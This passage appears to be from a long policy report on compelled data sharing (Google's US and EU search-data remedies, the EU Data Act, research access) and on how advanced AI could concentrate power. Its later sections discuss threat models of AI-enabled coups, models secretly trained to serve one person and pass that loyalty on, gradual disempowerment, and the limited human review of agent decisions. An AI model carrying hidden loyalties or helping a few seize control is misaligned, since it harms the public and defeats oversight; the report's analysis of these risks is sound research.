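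The committee also depends on information from Google's competitors, who may hesitate to share it if Google can read it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), issued on May 29, Mehta rejected Google's request to see everything the committee considers. Google's lawyers can see the main material behind a recommendation. They can see a rival's business plan only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the plan to assess whether the rival qualifies, and disputes over access can go to the court.

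Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" without a ban on payments for default placement, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Since habits and default settings explain much of Google's lead over Bing, a ban might help Bing more than the shared data would. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'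 For Search Appeal*.

Google also asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeal. Its filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, argued that disclosure would be irreversible and that users have an interest in what happens to their queries. Mehta refused in May because sharing was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again (MLex, 2026).

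### Why the EU order covers chatbots

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rivals anonymised search data since March 2024. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must do so. The decision is binding but carries no fine, and Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

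Google wanted to exclude chatbots, which it classified as virtual assistants. The Commission relied on the legal definition of an online search engine, which describes a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. A chatbot with search has a language model that writes the answer and a component that finds and ranks web pages. The Commission concluded that this component does the same job as an ordinary search engine, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that analysed the decision's reasoning.

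Chatbot developers may therefore use the data to improve how their products find information, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* also bars anyone from using the data for advertising profiles or to copy Google's results systematically. Google must include searches from its AI Mode, but the Commission has left data from Google's Gemini chatbot for later talks. If people ask Gemini more of their questions, a growing share of what Google learns from them will fall outside the order.

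To qualify, a company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can turn away companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk. An independent auditor must check each company's safeguards before the company gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

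Google based its earlier price on what it thought the data were worth. A company with less than €500 million in European search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for a full quarter's data, and one with more than €1 billion about €9.9 million. Under the decision, Google can charge the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Very large recipients may have to pay an extra margin.

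Companies that receive the data share the common costs equally, which puts a heavier burden on small companies. If preparing the dataset costs €10 million and five companies take part, each pays €2 million, whether it has 50,000 users or 50 million. Google does not have to announce its final price until January 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the new terms will be cheaper for small search engines.

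Google has appealed, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported on September 29. Google argues that the data rules lack adequate safeguards and that users would not know about or consent to the sharing. Such an appeal asks the EU's General Court to annul the decision but does not suspend it, so sharing begins in January unless the court intervenes.

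### What Google's privacy threshold removed

Google's earlier European dataset shows how privacy rules can make shared data almost useless. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It released figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it. These thresholds removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries, but only 30 to 40 percent of query volume.

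The two figures are consistent because most distinct queries are rare. For example, 1,000 searches might consist of 65 people each typing the same ten popular queries and another 350 people each typing one query that nobody else does. The threshold removes 350 of the 360 distinct queries, or 97 percent, but only 35 percent of the searches. The rival receives the ten popular queries, which it probably handles well already, but not the rare ones it needs.

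The data were also four and a half months old on average when they arrived. Only one company took a licence, and it bought just a small sample.

The new method applies the threshold to the parts of a query instead of the whole. Software first picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the remaining text into words. A query survives if more than 50 signed-in users in Europe have searched for each of its parts in 13 months, and if it is not unusually long. Here is how the two rules would treat three queries, with invented numbers of users:

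| Query | Users who typed exactly this | Google's earlier rule | New EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Dublin | 40,000 | Released | Released |
| Bus from Dundrum to Red Cow | 3 | Removed | Released, because every word is common |
| A private person's name and home address | 1 | Removed | Removed, because few people search for that address |

The Commission calculates that the new threshold removes only 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries. Recipients will get daily batches of data that is at least a week old, including the order of clicks and the time people spent on results. They can keep it for up to 13 months.

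Other steps are meant to hide who typed each query. Google must delete account names, IP addresses and exact times. It can give the searcher's region only if at least 1,000 signed-in users there searched that day in the same language and on the same type of device. If there are too few, it gives only the country, and if the country also has too few, it deletes the query. Google must also break up search histories so that a recipient can see at most three related queries in a row from one person.

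### Whether recipients could identify people

Google objects that common words can identify someone when they appear together. A query about divorce for the deputy head of a particular village school might be unusual only in its combination of words. Being one of 1,000 people in a region would offer the searcher little protection if no one else in that group would ask the same question.

The Commission replies that the law protects the person who typed the query, not everyone mentioned in it. Someone other than the deputy head might have typed this one. But many people search for themselves, and a curious employee at a company that receives the data might correctly guess that the deputy head typed it.

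In April 2026 Google said its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset, including some about pregnancy, to named users. According to PPC Land, the testing as a whole lasted at least two months, used one week of Irish data and involved 10 to 15 engineers. Google tested an April draft that had much smaller groups than the final rule requires. The Commission found that the examples were carefully chosen worst cases, and that Google had not shown it could find a specific person, identify people at random or do so on a large scale.

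The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. A language model proposed 30,000 possible groups of queries, and the experts examined the five most sensitive. None directly identified anyone. In another test, with 1,000 queries to choose from, the method grouped queries on similar topics correctly as little as 10 percent of the time, and did hardly better than chance with unrelated ones. Google found an error in the experts' report, which gave the success rate for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 as 20 percent when it was about 50 percent.

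It is unclear how often people could be identified, because five groups are too few to show that it is rare and Google's worst cases aren't representative. The strongest argument for the new method is that it breaks up search histories. AI agents that identified people in the old AOL records were given each person's queries already linked over months, whereas a recipient in Europe would first have to reconstruct such links. Better AI could make that easier, and the Commission plans to review the rules within two years.

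Contracts are supposed to cover the remaining risk by requiring recipients to keep the data in a separate system and forbidding them to combine the data with other records or try to identify anyone. Google argues that recipients will be tempted to compare records because they are search engines with many of the same users, and that nobody could reliably detect it. Audits and access logs should deter a company from comparing records systematically, but they are less likely to catch one employee who recognises a neighbour in the data.

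Google also has commercial reasons to resist. During the public consultation it contacted more than 60 outside organisations and experts, and it confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Its technical objections may still be right, but this is a good reason to want them tested by people whom neither Google nor the Commission has hired.

### The Data Act and data from machines

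The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives anyone who owns or rents a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, free access to the data it generates. They can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to another company, which usually pays the manufacturer reasonable compensation. Small companies and non-profit researchers pay no more than the cost of providing the data. A farmer could, for example, let an independent mechanic see a tractor's sensor readings.

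The law bars the largest platforms from receiving data this way, and recipients may not use the data to develop a competing tractor. The law mostly covers raw readings, not the conclusions a manufacturer has drawn from them. Recipients must also persuade customers one at a time to share their data. A mechanic who persuades 2,000 of a manufacturer's 100,000 customers will learn a lot about common faults. But a fault that affects one tractor in 10,000 will appear about ten times in the manufacturer's records and probably not at all in hers.

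Little public evidence exists yet on how many customers use these rights, and the duty to design new products for easy access began only in September 2026. Open banking in Britain suggests that take-up can be slow but substantial. Since 2018 the largest banks have had to share a customer's account data, free of charge, with other authorised companies if the customer agrees. Open banking took more than seven years to reach 15 million users.

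Requiring consent gives customers some control, but they may feel pressure to agree. Once most borrowers let lenders see their accounts, a lender may charge more to those who refuse, suspecting that they have something to hide.

### Public datasets and access for researchers

Developers can use public datasets without negotiating with an owner, as they do in weather forecasting. Since 1971, biologists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that anyone can download. Public funders pay most of its cost. Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and a University of Washington team used it to train a competing system, RoseTTAFold. Both teams published their methods in 2021.

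Public funding can end, however. In May 2025 the US weather agency NOAA stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters. The non-profit Climate Central hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the database that October. It could do this because much of the underlying information was available elsewhere, which would not be true of a private payroll database.

Governments can't simply publish medical records. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers and gives approved researchers, including those at companies, access for a fee. Public and charitable funders have paid for most of the project, and scientists have published more than 10,000 papers using its data. From 2029, a new EU system will let approved applicants study medical records inside secure computer systems, for fees that go towards the cost. Its rules forbid using the records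 to make decisions against individual patients, for example about insurance.

Researchers can also use data to examine the companies that hold it. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The companies pay to supply it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the same law on August 31, 2026. The additional duties apply four months after such a decision, so researchers may soon be able to study ChatGPT's search function in ways that sharing data with its rivals would not allow.

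### Bargaining as a group

Ann and Ben, the two platform users in the earlier example, sold their data cheaply because each person's data revealed 81 percent of what the platform wanted to know about the other. If Ann values her privacy at $5 and Ben values his at $8, the platform can buy from them separately for a total of $2.47. If they bargain together, they can refuse anything below $13, and the platform would still gain from paying up to $20.

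A group has trouble withholding enough data when millions of people supply it. If 60 percent of a million users withdraw their records, the typical error in an average calculated from the remaining 400,000 rises by 58 percent but is still tiny. A group has more power if its members hold facts that the buyer can't learn from anyone else. Independent sellers who agree on a price may also break competition law unless legislators exempt them.

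The most visible examples of such bargaining involve news publishers, though they concern the use of news on platforms rather than AI training. After Australia passed a law in 2021 to force negotiations, Google and Meta made deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year. Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. In Canada, Meta blocked news on its platforms in 2023 instead of paying, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a publishers' collective distributes. Publishers had less leverage over a buyer that was willing to do without their news.

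A group can also ask for explanations instead of money. Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal, supported by a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, used European privacy law to demand information about automated decisions to close their accounts. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam largely agreed with them and found that human involvement in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic. The drivers could win this without a rival to Uber because the law gave them a right to answers.

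### More suppliers, more copies

Orders to share data don't give the public that kind of right. Google's rivals will have to show auditors how they protect search data, but not how they decide which websites to recommend. A shop that disappears from a rival's results will have no new way to find out why. The American committee can read Google's source code, but its members must keep what they learn confidential and may not make public statements about their work.

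Competition can still pressure a search engine to serve its users well because dissatisfied users can switch, but Dana can't choose which payroll database her state uses to check her hours. If a law made Equifax share its records with competitors, the state might pay less for each query. But Dana still wouldn't see the payroll dates or the software's settings, and she might have to correct the same mistake in several databases.

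Wider sharing also gives criminals more places to steal data from. As a hypothetical example, if each company holding a set of records has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach every year, one company has about a 5 percent chance of a breach over five years. With ten such companies whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 39 percent. Equifax's 2017 breach alone exposed data on about 147 million people.

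Lawful recipients of data can also cause harm. According to the Federal Trade Commission, General Motors sold detailed records of people's driving without their informed consent, and insurers used the records to set prices. In January 2026 the commission finalised an order barring the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies. Sharing the records had ended General Motors' exclusive hold on them, but it had also let insurers monitor how their customers drove.

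## Advanced AI and control by a few

An insurer that buys driving records still needs people to set prices, answer complaints and defend its decisions in court. Those people limit what its managers can do, because some of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents did most of the work, the same records would give the managers more power. The strongest argument that advanced AI could put a few people in control of an institution has four steps:

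1. Capable AI agents can read all the data an organisation holds and act on them.
2. Its leaders then need fewer employees, so fewer people can stop them by refusing an order.
3. Agents make decisions faster than courts, auditors and journalists can review them.
4. Whoever controls the agents therefore controls the institution, whatever its charter or the law says.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

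The best evidence that agents can do an organisation's work comes from software development. In a study of sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An Anthropic study from early 2026 found few agents outside software development, according to The Decoder. Access also limits what agents can do. For example, an agent can read a tax file only if someone connects it to the tax office's database.

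People have stopped attempts to take power by refusing orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 employees, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the order has a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 60 percent if it needs only ten employees. Real employees influence one another and leaders can replace them, so the figures show only that an order is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people.

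AI already reduces the number of people needed for some sensitive work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, which fits the experiments in which agents profiled people for less than a dollar each. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also envisages companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. But the remaining employees may be harder to replace, and some are willing to speak up. A Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

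Developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but the copies of a model would tend to all refuse a given order or all obey it. Whoever sets the model's rules would then decide whether the order is carried out, which used to depend on many people's separate judgement.

People can check only a small share of what AI agents do, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people examine about 50 of them. These are a company's checks on itself, and outsiders see far less. Still, a court doesn't have to review every decision if it can suspend the whole system, as Judge Sooknanan did with the new SAVE until the Supreme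 Court intervened.

The weakest step is the claim that whoever controls the agents controls the institution. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares administrative AI to a powerful chancellor who decides what the ruler hears. It argues that Robodebt insulated Australia's cabinet from the effects of its policy in this way. But the government had legal warnings from 2014 onwards and carried on.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a more precise mechanism. To make AI usable and accountable, agencies turn official judgement into stable criteria and repeatable checks. Politicians who later take office can study those criteria from the inside and learn how far they can go without the checks flagging them. The paper uses a formal model, so it explains how such manipulation could work but not how often it happens.

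Institutions also depend on outsiders. People who controlled every agent in Dana's Medicaid agency could end her coverage, but a court could order the agency to restore it and the legislature could cut the agency's budget. Controlling the agents would be enough only if they also controlled the courts and the legislature, or if nobody could run the agency without the agents. The second condition is easier to imagine, given how long Michigan and the British tax authority have depended on their contractors.

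### Seizure, drift or neither

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought identify three ways AI could help a small group deliberately seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally. A developer could secretly train models to serve one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument is based on what future systems may be able to do and on how past coups succeeded or failed.

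*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. It argues that institutions respond to people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions need their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of GDP. A government funded by income taxes has good reason to want educated, healthy and cooperative citizens. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits funded the state. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out. Companies and countries that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that didn't.

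Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports their mechanism but also suggests a limit. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens heavily.

Some routes to control by a few fall between a coup and a slow drift. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that the owners of AI could turn economic dominance into political power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect real users' judgement, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous agents. In that period, people with the best AI assistance would be the most likely to gain power.

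Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, which they define as people losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it. Someone who predicts this has to explain why elections, courts, rival institutions and replacement systems would all fail to correct the problem. This requirement is useful because people often treat evidence that power has become concentrated as evidence that it will stay so. But it is a hard standard for policymakers to wait for, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent until it is too late to prevent it.

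Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government will organise, and that the resulting conflict could slow AI down, reverse its adoption or have effects nobody predicted. Past technologies met similar resistance. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the near future, while workers, soldiers and officials are still hard to replace.

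Much of this disagreement is about what voting would still achieve. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies, in effect, that people could keep these powers while real power moves elsewhere, because institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Outsiders can partly test this by checking, after an election or a court ruling, whether an agency's software changed, how long the change took, and whether the agency could have made it without the supplier's agreement.

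### What 272 experts thought in late 2025

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

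For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody took extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that people took practical, cost-effective ones.

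| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no extra measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent. The experts seemed less hopeful about reducing power centralisation than about reducing competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states. When they assumed practical measures were taken, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about two-fifths for power centralisation and by more than half for competitive dynamics. But the survey didn't specify the measures, so the experts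 may have had different policies in mind.

The 18 percent figure (confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent) is for a category that combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it isn't an estimate of permanent disempowerment. An expert could give a high rating because they expected a $100 billion loss, without expecting anyone to seize a government.

The respondents were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk, and 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues report that respondents disagreed more about risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate, including power centralisation. The study is good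 evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it gives only weak support for any estimate of how probable the danger is.

### Whether data still matter as AI improves

To explain power centralisation, the experts stressed economies of scale in computing and the advantages of having the best models. If they are right, private records may become less important. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described an extreme case in which AI designs its own successors and only computing power limits progress.

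Spending in 2026 supports part of this view, since Anthropic's computing bill far exceeds any reported budget for training environments. But better models have not clearly reduced the need for fresh text, because the substitutes Qin and colleagues tested helped larger models less than smaller ones.

Nor can a better model supply a missing fact about a particular person, and a formula shows how much error remains without it. Suppose Y is 1 if a claimant worked enough hours and 0 if not, X is the records the agency has, and f(X) is the model's predicted probability. The average squared error of the predictions splits into two parts:

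average error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (E[Y | X] − f(X))²

The error has two parts: the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible use of the records, and the model's own mistake. Dana's model gave her a 30 percent chance of having met the requirement. Suppose that 70 percent of people with records like hers had met it. The unavoidable part is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the model's mistake adds (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16, for a total of 0.37. A perfect model could reduce the error only to 0.21, while the mid-April payroll would reduce it to zero.

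The same is true of firms and machines. A model can estimate how often a type of generator fails, but ERCOT needs a live reading to know that a particular generator has just stopped. Even the best weather models start each forecast from recent measurements.

Better AI can still weaken a company that holds such records, by making it cheaper to get the facts elsewhere. An AI agent could phone Dana, ask for her pay slips and read the photographs she sends. How much business Equifax would lose, if any, depends on whether states accept that evidence and claimants answer. An agent couldn't get a firm's unpublished accounts or a grid's sensor readings this way without the owner's permission.

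Data seem to be becoming less important for building general models, while computing power and model access are becoming more important. But current records are as important as ever for decisions about particular people, firms and machines, and a more capable model can do more with them. The most power would belong to someone who had both the records and the best models, such as a government that linked its records and ran the best agents on them.

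### Capability that outsiders can't see

An AI developer can have a more capable model than anyone outside the company can use. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluator METR found that the model could handle tasks lasting at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could then measure. Public tests are also a poor measure of how much a model speeds up its developer's own research.

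By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. The method depends heavily on Claude itself. IT之家 reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then had Claude investigate how staff did them and a separate copy of Claude rate how automated they were.

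AP (2026) reported that an outside assessment found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster development can widen the gap between insiders and everyone else even if a company releases models on the same schedule. For example, if a company uses each model privately for four months before release, doubling the pace of development means those four months contain as much progress as eight months did before.

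The public cannot examine most of the evidence for that assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even with the full evidence, its researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

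Companies have begun to publish a little more. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic followed on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss can help forecast how strong a model will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

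### What would spread control

Competition between models gives customers alternatives, but the choice is still narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites figures attributing 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it warns that a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once. Tom Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy from several developers, partly so that a hidden loyalty in one model could not spread through the whole state. But competition also lets a customer whose supplier refuses an order look for another that will accept it, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

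Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run. They let a city auditor or a small charity use capable AI without a developer's permission and without sending private records elsewhere. They don't provide computing power or access to anyone else's data, and a developer's best private model may be much more capable. They also remove a safeguard, because a minister who wanted obedient agents could download a model and train away its tendency to refuse. Open weights therefore take power from developers but may give more to whoever runs an institution. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe.

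Divided custody of data addresses that problem more directly. The body that holds payroll records could answer only whether Dana worked at least 80 hours in March, without handing over her file, and could log every question. If each custodian had a 10 percent chance of going along with an unlawful request, a request that needed two independent custodians would succeed 1 percent of the time. They would have to be independent in practice, with different people appointing their managers. Britain's border officers found that errors are harder to correct when other bodies own the records, so a divided system also needs a quick way to send corrections back.

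Legal duties could make particular people responsible for what their AI agents do. *How to Count AIs* proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, with human owners, so that courts can tell whose agent caused a harm. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose in *The Digital Gorilla* to divide authority over AI among many public and private bodies that check one another, much as federal constitutions divide power. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers least to people whose governments already operate without such checks.

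Requiring companies to open their systems to inspectors would address the secrecy around private models. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. A law could give a regulator the evidence that METR had to leave out, and require the regulator to keep trade secrets confidential. Inspectors would also have to keep insiders from learning exactly what they check. Choosing cases at random and changing the tests every year would make it harder for an official to prepare than if inspectors followed a published checklist.
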